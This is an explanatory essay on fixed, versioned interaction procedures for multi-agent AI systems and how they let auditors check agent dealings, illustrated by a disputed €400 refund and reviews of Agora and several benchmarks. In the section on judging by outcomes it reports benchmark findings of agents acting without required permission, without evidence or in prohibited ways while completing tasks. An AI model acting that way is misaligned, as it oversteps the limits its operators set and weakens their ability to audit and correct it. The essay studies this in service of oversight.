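# Fixed, versioned interaction procedures in multi-agent AI systems and how they make audits possible

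## What an auditor needs to know about a dealing between agents

A fixed, versioned interaction procedure is a written set of rules for one kind of dealing between AI agents, kept so that anyone can later find the exact wording that applied to a particular dealing. Auditors need it most, because when someone disputes a refund or loan that two agents arranged, the auditor has to compare what the agents did with what the rules required at the time, and the rules may have changed since.

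An agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that chooses and carries out actions for someone. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits for the user, an agent plans and calls outside tools, often with nobody watching. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for consumer credit. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts, such as the lender in that case, or a shop whose agent answers complaints and pays refunds. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages to get something done. The agents may share an operator, as at the lender, where one agent directed others that verified documents, fetched credit-bureau data and worked out which policies applied. They may also have different operators, as when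 a customer's shopping agent asks a shop's agent for a refund.

An interaction procedure sets the rules for one kind of dealing: who takes which role, which messages they may send and in what order, what the messages mean, what limits apply and what happens when something fails. A procedure document is the written text of one version. Without one, agents coordinate through whatever their prompts contain. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes a general shift from such improvisation to "explicit machine-readable contracts". General standards for carrying messages, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) for other agents, are part of this shift, but they don't set the rules of a particular dealing, such as how much a shop's agent may refund.

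A session is a bounded series of messages between identified parties about one matter, such as all the messages between two agents about a faulty coffee machine. A log records what happened, for example that the shop's agent paid €400 at 14:05. Two cryptographic tools help protect these records. A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text or file, and it changes if the content changes, even by a single space. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a mail gateway that computes the hash of every attachment it delivers. If that hash matches the one in the sending agent's log, both entries concern the same file. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but others can check. It lets an auditor tell whose key signed a log entry and whether anyone has altered the entry since.

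### The refund at 14:05

For example, a shop might let its agent refund up to €500 without a person's approval. A customer's agent opens a session with the shop's agent at 13:50 about a coffee machine. At 14:00 the shop introduces a new version of the procedure, which lowers the limit to €250. At 14:05, in the same session, the shop's agent refunds €400 without a person's approval.

If the procedure changes during a session, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent had the right to pay, even from a log that records every message and payment to the second, with a valid signature on each entry. If the version in force when a session opens governs it to the end, the agent stayed €100 under its limit. If the new version governs every payment from 14:00 on, the agent went €150 over. A shop could sensibly adopt either rule, and the timestamps would be the same under both. The log therefore also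 needs an entry naming the version that governed the session.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this kind of gap. Deciding whether an action complied with a machine-checkable policy π requires a set of fields F. If any field in F is missing from every recorded step that bears on π, applying π to the log returns ⊥ ("undecidable"), however many other events the log holds. The paper's examples of missing fields are facts about the action, such as whether somebody approved it. The version also becomes a required field when the rule is "no refund above the limit in the version that governs the session".

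Zhao reaches the same conclusion by comparing two possible histories, a method that suits the refund case well. In one history the shop had tied the session to the €500 text, and in the other to the €250 text, but the messages and payments are identical. Anyone who judges from those entries alone must reach the same verdict in both histories, so either verdict, "allowed" or "not allowed", would be wrong in one of them. The auditor should therefore answer "undecidable" and name the record that would have settled the matter.

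Agents' actions can be recorded separately from the standard used to judge them. In an experiment in *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), one language model turned each of 900 agent runs into a ledger of actions and outcomes that did not depend on any policy. Another model then checked policies against the ledger without seeing the original run. With narrative ledgers, it did at least as well as the same model did on the full runs. Auditors can therefore write one record and check it many times, but they can also check a good record against almost any standard. The same ledger of the refund would pass under one of the shop's texts and fail under the other, however well it was written.

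### Why each session needs one fixed text

The standards body IEEE defines a software audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to the applicable "regulations, standards, guidelines, plans, specifications, and procedures". The word that causes the trouble is "applicable". Spelled out, the argument for fixing procedures runs as follows:

1. An audit compares a record of conduct with a standard of conduct.
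2. The auditor must be able to identify the standard. On the afternoon of the refund, "the shop's refund policy" is a name for two different texts.
3. The text must be the same now as it was then. If the shop can edit the old version after the event, the auditor ends up checking yesterday's payment against today's wording.
4. The auditor must be able to obtain and read the text. A hash is enough to recognise a text but useless for reconstructing one that everybody has lost.
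5. So each session must refer to one fixed text, and somebody must keep that text.

Zhao bases the definition of an auditable claim on ordinary assurance work, where a practitioner asks, before accepting an engagement, whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained. A claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records an auditor can obtain and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "A person approves every external email" fails because it gives no policy version, period or records. "Every attachment the agent emailed outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7" can qualify if the records exist. The shop's equivalent would be that every refund its agent paid without approval that day stayed within the limit in the version governing its session.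 An auditor can find such a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

Zhao's case is constructed and includes no measurements. The best evidence that the version question arises in practice comes from the credit business that Guda and colleagues describe. Its compliance team changed the identity-checking policy so that applicants above a certain credit score could skip an extra verification step. An automated feed delivered the new document, but the required approver had not yet signed off on it, so the agent kept retrieving the old version and putting customers through a check that the firm had abolished. Internal audit found the problem, which both the agent and the operational monitoring had missed. As part of the remedy, the system now records the document's identifier, its version hash and the time in the case record whenever the agent retrieves a policy.

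This is one deployment, described by people who worked on it, and they don't say how many customers were affected. Still, it shows that an agent can use one version while its operator believes another is in force. If the shop's agent had logged "limit applied: €500", the auditor would know which text the agent had read, but not which text it should have read. An auditor needs both a record of the version the agent used and a record of the version that governs the session.

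Several recent designs put the version into the record. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) requires an event record to contain at least a policy identifier and a policy version, among other items; its example entry links a human approval to "AI-GOV-07 version 1.3". In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), each final decision to accept or reject a proposal includes the version of the protocol that the system applied. A label such as "1.3" is reliable only if nobody reassigns it to a different text. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which simulated markets of competing agents under a public rule document, guarded against this by recording hashes of the document next to an append-only log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets a weaker requirement. It will oblige high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events,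 from December 2027 for a first group of uses, but as Zhao points out, it does not specify which records settle a given claim.

The shop can still change its rules when a procedure is fixed. It may lower its limit at two o'clock and raise it again at three, but it may not alter an existing version. Each new limit requires a new text with a new hash, and the old text stays in the archive for as long as anyone might question a session that ran under it. The shop's agent also keeps some discretion. Within the limit, it can ask for a photograph of the coffee machine, offer a repair, or decide that €100 is fair and €400 is not.

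### Committing to a rule in advance

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) presents an earlier version of this idea from law and computer science, in a discussion of computers that grant visas, score borrowers and pick taxpayers for audit. Kroll and colleagues observe that publishing a rule does not settle the doubts of the people subject to it. A taxpayer picked for audit can read the whole selection rule and still wonder whether the tax office used it or an official singled them out. Their answer is procedural regularity, which requires a decision-maker to announce its rules and then apply those same rules to everyone.

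An auditor needs to check four properties of a decision process. The decision-maker must have used the same rule for every decision. It must have settled the rule completely, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whom the rule would affect. Anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision. If the rule calls for a random choice, no interested party may control the randomness.

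Their main tool is the cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. An agency computes a short string from the text of its rule and publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. Nobody can work out the rule from the string. Later, perhaps in court, the agency hands over the text and an opening key, and anyone can verify that this text and no other matches the published string. A commitment dated before the tax returns came in prevents a corrupt tax office from choosing its victims first and then writing a rule that selects them. A shop and a customer's agent don't need the secrecy, because both have to read the refund rules. A plain content hash can therefore serve much the same purpose for them, provided someone can show when the shop settled on the rules.

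A commitment does not guarantee that the agency can or will produce a meaningful text later. The agency can commit to gibberish, lose the text, or refuse to produce it. Observers will then know that something is wrong but not what, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body might punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file. This is why the argument above includes a separate step for availability.

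Approving a version also doesn't guarantee that it is the version that runs. US jurisdictions often require voting software to be certified before polling places may use it, but Kroll and colleagues note that in many cases officials under pressure to fix bugs or add functions ran updated versions that had not been certified.

Reproducibility is harder to achieve with agents. Kroll and colleagues handle randomness by recording a small seed from which a program can regenerate every random choice. A language model that gets the same complaint twice may still write different replies and settle on different sums, and most operators will be unable to replay it exactly. But the auditor of the refund doesn't need to reproduce the agent's decision to pay €400, only the check that the procedure requires, which is whether 400 exceeds the limit in the governing text. That check gives the same result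 every time. For agents, regularity therefore applies more to the limits on a decision than to the decision itself.

Procedural regularity also guarantees less than the word "accountable" may suggest, as Kroll and colleagues note, because a decision-maker can apply a bad rule consistently.

### Judging by outcomes instead

Since a regular procedure can be a bad one, one could argue that an auditor should look only at results, which are visible, are what people care about, and can be checked without finding an old text. Kim (2017) argued similarly in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replying to Kroll and colleagues that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code, so constraints on the decision process cannot guarantee that bias is absent. Suppose the shop's procedure asks every customer for a printed receipt. The agent may apply that rule identically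 in each session and still turn away one group of customers far more often than another, which an auditor would discover only by counting refunds by group.

Kim is right about this, and car sales provide a precedent. In a study that Kroll and colleagues cite, the legal scholar Ian Ayres tested how dealers negotiated and found that dealers offered women and members of minorities worse prices than white men, even when they used the same bargaining strategy. Reading the dealers' sales manuals would probably not have revealed this disparity.

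Outcomes are much weaker evidence of whether anyone broke a rule. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act as advocates for patients, measured both outcomes and rule-breaking. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 (28%) of those successful runs. They lacked a necessary permission in 164 of the 254, acted or wrote without evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88 (a run can count in more than one category). The share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of its successes, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Ranking these models by outcomes alone would therefore mislead an auditor.

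*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a completed task that fails a check on procedure or service quality. It found this in about 27% of the successes of the older model GPT-5 and in up to 78% of those of a Mistral model. Two of its six measures concern service quality, so these figures may overstate rule-breaking in the narrow sense. Some breaches are also trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for violations in runs with a perfect outcome score, and in 449 of the 723 instances it reports, an agent had written to the user and called a tool in the same message, which few customers would notice. The significance of a breach count therefore depends on which rules were broken.

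Outcomes also don't show who was at fault. The shop lost €400, but its agent may have ignored a €250 limit that it had received. The agent may never have received the new text, as at the credit business, in which case whoever should have delivered it is at fault. The customer's agent may have lied about the state of the coffee machine. Or everyone may have followed the rules, and a €500 limit was too high. Each case needs a different remedy, though the loss is the same. Kroll and colleagues make a similar complaint about an experiment on online advertising, which showed that changing a user's stated gender changed the job advertisements displayed but could not identify the mechanism.

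The last of those possibilities is that the rule itself was at fault. The shop can tell that a limit is too high only from results, and one refund is not enough. It would have to compare its losses in sessions under the €500 text with its losses in sessions under the €250 text, so it needs to know which text governed each session.

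## Deciding when a procedure is worth fixing

A shop that pays refunds every day has good reason to write a fixed refund procedure, because it will use the procedure thousands of times and customers will dispute some of the results. It has much less reason to write one for a single customer who offers a broken coffee machine and €30 in exchange for a grinder and a repair voucher. The shop's agent and the customer's agent can settle that trade in ordinary language.

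Free conversation suits new cases because a language model can respond to whatever the other side brings up. But operators pay for model calls in every exchange, and an auditor has to read the conversation to find out what the agents agreed. A fixed procedure takes work to write, but ordinary code can often run it afterwards, and an auditor can check a refund, for example, against a number in the procedure. An operator therefore has to estimate how often the procedure will be used, how often a case won't fit it, and how often anyone will audit the results.

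### Rules, standards and gaps

Lawyers face the same choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an "excessive speed" is a standard, which a court interprets after the event. Kaplow (1992) compared their costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out in advance which conduct to allow. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to work out what a standard requires before they act, and a court has to do it again afterwards.

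Whether a procedure is worth fixing depends heavily on how often the same situation recurs. A legislature works out a speed limit once, whereas drivers and judges would have to interpret a ban on "excessive" speed each time it applied. If a situation is rare or differs each time, most of the work of writing a rule is wasted on cases that never arise.

Kaplow also expected rules to influence conduct more, since people can more easily find out what a rule requires. An agent told to pay "reasonable" refunds has to guess what an auditor will later consider reasonable, and the customer's agent has an incentive to argue for a generous reading. A fixed limit of €250 avoids this problem.

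Rules can be too broad or too narrow, but Kaplow treats this as separate from when a law gets its content. A fixed procedure can therefore be simple or complicated. The shop could set one limit for everything, or forty limits that depend on the product, its age and the customer's history.

Language models change both sides of Kaplow's comparison. They can draft a rule in seconds, which makes rules cheaper to create, and they can interpret a vague standard for a few cents. An operator can't determine from theory alone which effect is larger.

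The economic theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the 1980s on, starts from the premise that no contract covers everything. The parties can't foresee every event, would have to spend too much to describe the ones they can foresee, and couldn't always prove to a court which of them had happened. It therefore matters who has the right to decide in cases the contract doesn't cover. In Grossman and Hart's account, the owner of an asset has the right to decide how it is used in those cases.

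Suppose the shop's procedure allows refunds for 30 days, and on day 40 the manufacturer recalls the coffee machine because it can catch fire. If the procedure doesn't name anyone to decide such cases, the decision falls to whichever agent controls the money. The procedure could instead send every case it doesn't cover to a person at the shop, or let the agents negotiate up to a set amount. An auditor could then check whether the agents followed that clause, even though nobody had thought of recalls when writing it.

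### How Agora's agents move from conversation to procedure

In Agora, the agents themselves decide when to fix a procedure. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, designed it so that agents would use cheap program code for frequent exchanges and natural language for rare ones. Their term for a procedure document is "protocol document". It works as follows:

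1. Two agents that share no procedure write to each other in natural language. Their messages have a field for the hash of a procedure document, which stays empty.
2. An agent that requests services, which Marro and colleagues call a user, counts its exchanges with each server about each type of task. After 3 exchanges, it has its model check whether the server or a shared database already holds a suitable document. If neither does, it carries on in natural language.
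3. After 5 exchanges, the user negotiates a new document with the server and submits the text to the database. The server keeps its own count, which covers natural-language exchanges with all users. When that count reaches 10, the server asks for a negotiation with whichever user it is dealing with, and then starts again from zero.
4. From then on, the sender puts the document's hash in every message, along with at least one address where the text is available. A receiver that doesn't have the text downloads it, checks that it matches the hash and keeps a copy. A receiver that can't use the procedure returns the status "rejected".
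5. Either agent can have its model write a routine, which is program code that carries out its side of the procedure without further model calls. One side can use a routine while the other still uses a model, because both follow the same text.
6. If a routine fails unexpectedly, the agents go back to natural language.

Marro and colleagues picked the thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 for a demonstration and did not compare them with others.

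Agora's procedures are meant to save money, but they also help an auditor. Every message sent under a procedure carries the hash of the text it followed, although Agora uses SHA-1, a hash function for which attackers can produce two texts with the same hash. An empty hash field means that the message followed no procedure document. Auditing is weakest at the last step, when a case breaks a routine and the agents handle it without any text that an auditor could hold them to. Such cases are likely to be unusual, and many disputes start with unusual cases.

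Few other designs give agents this much freedom. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols and finds that only two, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), let agents negotiate new message formats while running. With the other seven, someone has to define the formats beforehand.

### What Agora's demonstrations measured

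In the smaller of two demonstrations, an agent called Alice, running on Llama 3 405B, managed bookings for guided tours of London and had to warn customers about heavy rain. Bob, running on GPT-4o, supplied weather forecasts. At first they communicated in natural language. They then agreed on a procedure in which Alice sends a date and a location, and Bob returns the temperature, the precipitation and either "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". Negotiating the procedure and writing each agent's routine for it cost $0.043 in model calls, while a natural-language exchange cost $0.020 on average. Fixing the procedure therefore paid off if they used it more than twice.

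The document that Alice and Bob agreed on is a good example of an incomplete contract. It has no word for fog, and it doesn't cover dates too far ahead to forecast or place names that several towns share. These gaps didn't matter for a few test queries about London.

The larger demonstration had 100 agents, of which 85 made requests and 15 offered services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food delivery. Marro and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly generated queries through the network. The model calls cost $7.67 with Agora, about a fifth of the $36.23 they cost with natural language throughout. The savings grew during the run as more agents came to rely on routines.

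Natural-language messages still accounted for 54% of Agora's cost (about $4.14). Checking whether an existing document was suitable took 22% ($1.69), writing routines 17% ($1.30) and negotiation 6% ($0.46). The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. The agents spent more than three times as much on looking for a suitable procedure as on negotiating new ones.

Sander and colleagues object that negotiating formats at run time adds so many tokens and so much delay that it severely reduces efficiency. They didn't measure this, and in the 100-agent network negotiation was the smallest expense. But that network was a favourable setting for negotiation, because a few agents sent a large share of the queries, so the same requests recurred, and every task took a single round of communication. The objection could well be right for agents that rarely interact more than once.

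The demonstrations measured cost, not auditability. Nobody gave an auditor the messages and asked what the agents had been allowed to do, and Marro and colleagues don't report how often either network gave correct answers. The models date from 2024, so their prices and abilities are out of date.

A later benchmark was less favourable to Agora. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared four protocols on the same tasks, with the same model, prompts and arrangement of agents. When teams of agents answered questions about documents, Agora's teams completed 6.27 tasks on average, compared with 9.29 for A2A, 7.28 for ANP and 5.25 for the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). In another test, a coordinator passed 1,000 questions to four workers. Each question took an average of 13.14 seconds with Agora and 9.66 seconds with ACP, the fastest protocol. In a third test, which shut down three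 of eight agents every two minutes, Agora's agents found answers at 81% of their earlier rate and A2A's at 99%.

Du and colleagues attribute Agora's delays partly to the work of choosing and validating a routine for each message. Their measurements make it doubtful that this is the full explanation, because packing and unpacking a message took Agora only 4 milliseconds with four workers, while the gap was 3.5 seconds. They also fixed the workflow in advance for every protocol, so Agora's agents had little to gain from negotiating one. The benchmark gives an idea of the overhead Agora's extra layer adds when it isn't needed, but it doesn't test the savings from routines that Marro and colleagues found.

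### A break-even calculation

A simple formula combines these costs. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies:

uses needed = F / (c − r − m + q·a)

F is the one-time cost of fixing the procedure. A free exchange costs c, and an exchange under the procedure costs r. Cases that don't fit the procedure add an expected cost m, averaged over all uses. Auditors check a share q of the exchanges, and the procedure saves them an amount a on each one they check. If the sum in brackets is zero or negative, the savings never cover F, however often the procedure is used.

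The weather demonstration gives F = $0.043 and c = $0.020, and r is close to zero once both sides have routines. The values below for misfits and audits are assumptions.

| Misfit cost per use (m) | Audit saving per use (q·a) | F divided by net saving | Fixing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 2.15 | from the third use |
| $0.010 | $0 | 4.3 | from the fifth use |
| $0.020 | $0 | no net saving | never |
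| $0.020 | $0.050 (1% of exchanges, $5 each) | 0.86 | from the first use |

A few misfits are enough to reach the third row. If one refund in 2,500 goes wrong because the procedure didn't foresee it, and the shop spends $50 putting it right, m is already $0.020. Audit savings can just as easily outweigh this cost. If each audit saves $5, which is a few minutes of a reviewer's time, checking one exchange in a hundred adds $0.05 to the value of every use. Audit savings are the least certain part of the calculation, since none of the experiments described here measured them.

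As models get cheaper, the case for fixing a procedure depends less on saving tokens and more on misfits and how often someone needs to check what happened. If the price of model calls fell to a tenth, F and c would too, and without misfits or audits the procedure would still pay from the third use. But a person's time would cost as much as before. With m at $0.010 and no audits, fixing would no longer pay, because each use would save $0.002 in model calls and lose $0.010 on misfits. With the audits, it would again pay from the first use.

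F can also be far higher than in the weather demonstration, where no person read the document. If someone at the shop spends an hour on it at $200, and m is $0.010, the shop needs about 20,000 uses to recover the cost without audits and about 3,300 with them. The shop must pay much of F again whenever it changes the procedure. If it revises its refund rules every week, it may never use one version often enough to recover the cost.

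Published break-even points vary just as widely. *Agora*'s weather procedure broke even after three uses. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes code for a task once, and the code then runs without the model. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens and handling a request with the model directly took 552, so the system broke even after about 17 requests. *AgentPRO* (2026), which combines several ways of optimizing agent workflows, used 35 million tokens up front and saved about 76,000 per run, so it would break even after about 462 runs. This last figure counts tokens, not money, and is an accounting example because the up-front tokens had already been used.

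Many such calculations leave out m. In the cost model of *Agentic Compilation* (2026), which concerns automated work on websites, an ordinary agent's cost doubles when the number of runs doubles, while a compiled workflow calls the model once however often it runs. This holds only while the website stays the same. *TraceCompiler* (2026), which turns records of past agent runs into mostly fixed workflows, acknowledges this risk. An agent that looks up a service's current format before using it can adapt when the format changes. A compiled workflow that skips the lookup may keep running and produce wrong results without an error message. The system doesn't version its workflows or check for such changes, and its evaluation leaves out the cost of compiling and how long a workflow stays usable. Silent errors are worse for an auditor than visible ones because the log doesn't show when the procedure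 stopped working correctly.

The model in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) does include failures. Whenever a stored program fails, an agent has to step in, which takes a full agent run. If the failure affected only one task, the program stays in use, but if the interface has changed, it is no longer usable. In the formula, the first kind of failure raises m, and the second adds F again.

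An operator has to decide whether to fix a procedure without knowing how many more times it will be used. Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last should rent until the total rent roughly equals the purchase price, and then buy. This never costs more than about twice what it would have cost with perfect foresight. At the weather demonstration's prices, the agents would converse twice and fix the procedure before the third exchange, for a total of at most $0.083, compared with $0.043 with foresight. Agora's threshold is later, at five exchanges, but waiting also gives the agents more examples of what the procedure must cover, an advantage the ski problem leaves out.

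### Whether fixed workflows do the job as well

Even a procedure that takes few resources isn't worth fixing if the agents do worse work under it. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that they should do better, at least on routine steps. In its example, an agent fetches eight web pages, summarizes each and writes a report. A three-line loop visits every page exactly once, whereas a model that chooses its own next step may fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth or stop too early. According to the paper, better models won't remove this problem, because a model samples its decisions from a probability distribution and sampling can't guarantee the right ones.

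That is true of guarantees, but a capable model may skip a page so rarely that nobody notices, or write the loop itself. The measured difference in quality can be small. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) compared a fixed pipeline with a model that controlled the steps itself, using both to translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The translations worked about equally well. For complex modules, the fixed pipeline used roughly 400,000 to 700,000 tokens, while the model-controlled version often needed 1.75 to 2.25 million. In the category with the largest difference, programs that read and write files in sequence, a successful translation cost about $40 with the fixed pipeline and over $140 with the model in control. The steps of translation are known in advance, so one would expect a fixed order to do well.

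*Compiled AI* also tested completion on 400 tasks in which a program has to call the right function, and the system completed 384 of them (96%). All 16 failures happened while the model was writing the code, and code that passed this stage always worked afterwards. This helps operators, who learn about a failure before any customer is involved. But the tasks were well defined, and a refund dispute in which the customer's account keeps changing would be harder to compile.

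*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) studied procedures that leave some of the work to a model. Compiling instructions for 87 agent tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $67, or about 77 cents per task, and cut token use with that model by 81% overall. Token use fell by 89% where programs covered every step, by 78% where some steps remained in natural language, and by 56% where the compiled procedure was only text for the model to read. These differences don't come from the format alone, because the groups contained different tasks and the ones that stayed textual had needed more model calls before compilation. Still, an operator can evidently keep most of the savings without turning every step into code.

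The best evidence in favour of freedom comes from *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), which compared ways of organizing groups of agents in more than 20,000 runs. In one arrangement, a coordinating agent assigned roles to the others, which then worked in parallel. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw the earlier agents' output before choosing its own role or sitting the task out. In a third, all the agents chose their roles at once, guided only by a record of roles from previous tasks.

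The fixed order with free roles did best. On a quality scale from 0.25 to 1, it scored 0.875 with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.767 for central assignment. The gains were similar with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. In a pilot with eight agents on the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the fixed order scored 0.724, central assignment 0.640 and full autonomy 0.503.

These results don't show that agents should do without fixed procedures. The best-performing arrangement fixed the order of work, and the least structured one came last. Central assignment also differs from following a written procedure, because the coordinator drew up a new plan for each task. And the agents in the fixed order had better information, since they could read finished work before contributing. Dochkina regards this as the main reason for their success, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing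 a role from the benefit of seeing what others have done.

A separate comparison did isolate the effect of roles. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, groups that chose their own roles scored slightly higher than groups with fixed ones, 0.594 against 0.574. With GLM-5, free choice lowered the score from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need more structure. However, the difference for Claude is small, the tasks were synthetic, and language models judged all the answers. An operator whose agents deal with strangers' agents also can't assume that those agents run on a strong model.

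Comparisons like these depend on what the experimenters hold constant. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) distinguishes tests that give each workflow the same computing budget from tests that let each one use what it normally would. The COBOL study is the second kind, which is useful to an operator who pays for the computing. In Dochkina's main comparison, the fixed order used 16 model calls and the coordinator used 17, so extra calls can't explain the better result.

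### Fixing the limits and leaving the rest free

An operator can script some parts of a procedure and leave others to the model. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) proposes a design in which program code determines the order of steps, the branches and the use of tools. The code also determines when and where the model works, "but not how it operates", so the model can reason as it likes within a step.

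For an audit, a procedure should fix whatever someone may later need to check: limits on money, required approvals, and the records the agents must keep. It can leave agents free to word their messages and look for solutions. In the shop's case, the procedure would set the €250 limit, name who can approve more and require a record of each approval. The agent would still choose how to settle a complaint within that limit. Few auditors would want to check those choices against a written procedure, and a procedure that prescribed them would soon fail to fit some cases.

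The agents also need to be able to ask what the other side means. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 agent protocols and found that most handle the delivery and format of messages well but offer little support for clarifying or verifying their meaning. Its example is a request to book a flight to Springfield. A travel agent would ask which Springfield the customer means, but a correctly formatted message can go through without that being settled. A refund procedure with a field for "item" has the same weakness if the customer bought two coffee machines. The shop can address this by letting the agents ask questions in natural language at any point before payment.

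Dochkina suggests dividing control over changes into three levels, though nobody has tried this in practice. Only people would set a system's mission and values. The system could propose changes to its standards, including those for audits, but people would have to approve them. It could change its coordination settings, such as batch sizes and thresholds, without approval. These settings need care because a refund limit is also a threshold, and a shop would probably not want its agents to raise it on their own after a successful trial. Even a harmless change to a setting requires a new version of the procedure if it could affect an auditor's verdict.

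Dividing the procedure this way also addresses the weak point in Agora's last step. When a routine fails, the shop's agent can return to natural language to find out what the customer wants. Any resulting payment should still carry the hash of the refund procedure and stay within that procedure's limit, so that the rules about money still apply when the agents abandon the message format.

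## Writing the procedure and giving each version an identity

The shop can use the checklist in *Aries RFC 0003* (Hardman, 2019) to write down its fixed refund procedure. Aries was a project for software agents that exchange digital credentials. The RFC defines a protocol as "a recipe for a stateful interaction", meaning one in which the next permitted step depends on the earlier ones. The recipe needs a name and version, a unique identifier, roles, messages, rules about states and order, and "constraints that provide trust and incentives". It also lists the events that can change the state, including messages, errors and timeouts.

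When agents pay out money, those constraints matter most, because they include spending limits and approvals. And since language models interpret the messages, the text should define its terms and units. In short form, the version that the shop introduced at 14:00 could read:

1. Roles: the shop's agent may offer and pay refunds for the shop. The customer's agent may request and accept them for the buyer named on the order.
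2. Messages: the customer's agent sends a request with the order number, serial number, reason and amount. The shop's agent makes an offer or refuses. The customer's agent accepts or declines the offer. The shop's agent pays only after an acceptance.
3. Questions: until payment, either agent may ask questions in ordinary language.
4. Meanings: an item is one physical object with one serial number. Amounts are in euros and include tax but not delivery charges. Times are in UTC.
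5. Limit: the shop's agent may pay up to €250 per item without approval. Earlier refunds for the same item count towards the limit.
6. Approval: above the limit, a member of the refunds team must approve the exact amount before the shop's agent offers it.
7. Time limits: the buyer has 30 days from delivery to send a request. An offer lapses after 24 hours.
8. Errors: if the payment system doesn't confirm a payment, the shop's agent finds out whether the money has left before it tries again.
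9. Fallback: cases that this text doesn't cover go to the refunds team. Clauses 5 and 6 apply even if the agents abandon the message format.
10. End: the session ends with a confirmed payment, a refusal, a declined or lapsed offer, or a handover to the refunds team.

Some of these clauses close loopholes. Without the second sentence of clause 5, the shop's agent could refund €400 for one coffee machine in two payments of €200, each within the limit. Without clause 8, it might pay twice, because a payment can go through even if the confirmation gets lost. The text still has gaps. For instance, after a refusal, the customer's agent could keep opening new sessions with better stories until one works.

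Clause 1 is about authority. Hardman distinguishes between a protocol's participants, which are the agents that send the messages, its parties, which are the people or organisations responsible for its goals, and its controllers, who make the decisions. In a remote chess game, software passes on the moves that the players choose. In a €400 refund under this text, the shop's agent is a participant, the shop is a party, and the member of the refunds team who approves the sum is a controller. A record of only the agents' messages would omit the controller.

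### What a plausible text leaves open

Marro and colleagues print in full the weather document that Alice and Bob negotiated. At first sight, it looks competently written. It gives units for temperature and precipitation and describes every value in Bob's reply as a prediction "for that day".

But the document doesn't specify whether Bob should send the day's highest, lowest or average temperature. It also gives no time zone and doesn't define when the day starts. British meteorologists, for example, traditionally measure a day's rainfall from nine in the morning to nine the next morning. Alice needs to warn customers about heavy rain during a tour, and a daily total is of limited use for that because twelve millimetres could fall in a cloudburst at 3 a.m. or all through the afternoon.

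The document's example makes this worse, because its sample reply for New York combines 5 millimetres of precipitation with the word "cloudy". One programmer might write a routine that warns customers when the word is "rainy", and another might write one that warns them when precipitation reaches 5 millimetres. Only the second routine would send a warning for the sample reply, but both would follow the text, so an auditor couldn't fault either programmer.

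The document also contains no error messages. In Agora, an agent should return the status "failure" only for errors that the document doesn't cover. If the document specifies how to handle an error, the agent returns "success" and puts the error message in the body of the reply. If the document did include error messages, an auditor who counted "success" statuses would therefore include some exchanges in which Bob had provided no forecast.

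An easy way to look for such gaps would be to have two models independently write routines from the same text, then compare how the routines handle unusual cases. This wouldn't catch every gap, because both models might fill one with the same wrong guess.

### What machines can check and people can read

The customer, the shop's managers and a judge can all read a procedure written in plain language. Writing it in a more formal notation allows programs to do some of the checking.

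| Form | What a program can check | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | Whether the text has changed | Nearly everything else, unless a language model interprets the text |
| Message schema | Fields, number formats, permitted values | What the fields mean and in which order messages may come |
| State machine | Who may send which message next, and when time has run out | Whether a message is true or sensible |
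| Electronic institution | Roles, order, movement between linked conversations, some obligations | Anything the designers didn't define |
| Commitment protocol | Who owes what to whom, and whether they have delivered | Whether the events that create or settle a debt really happened |
| Session types | Whether program code could send a message out of order | Amounts and other content, in the basic versions |

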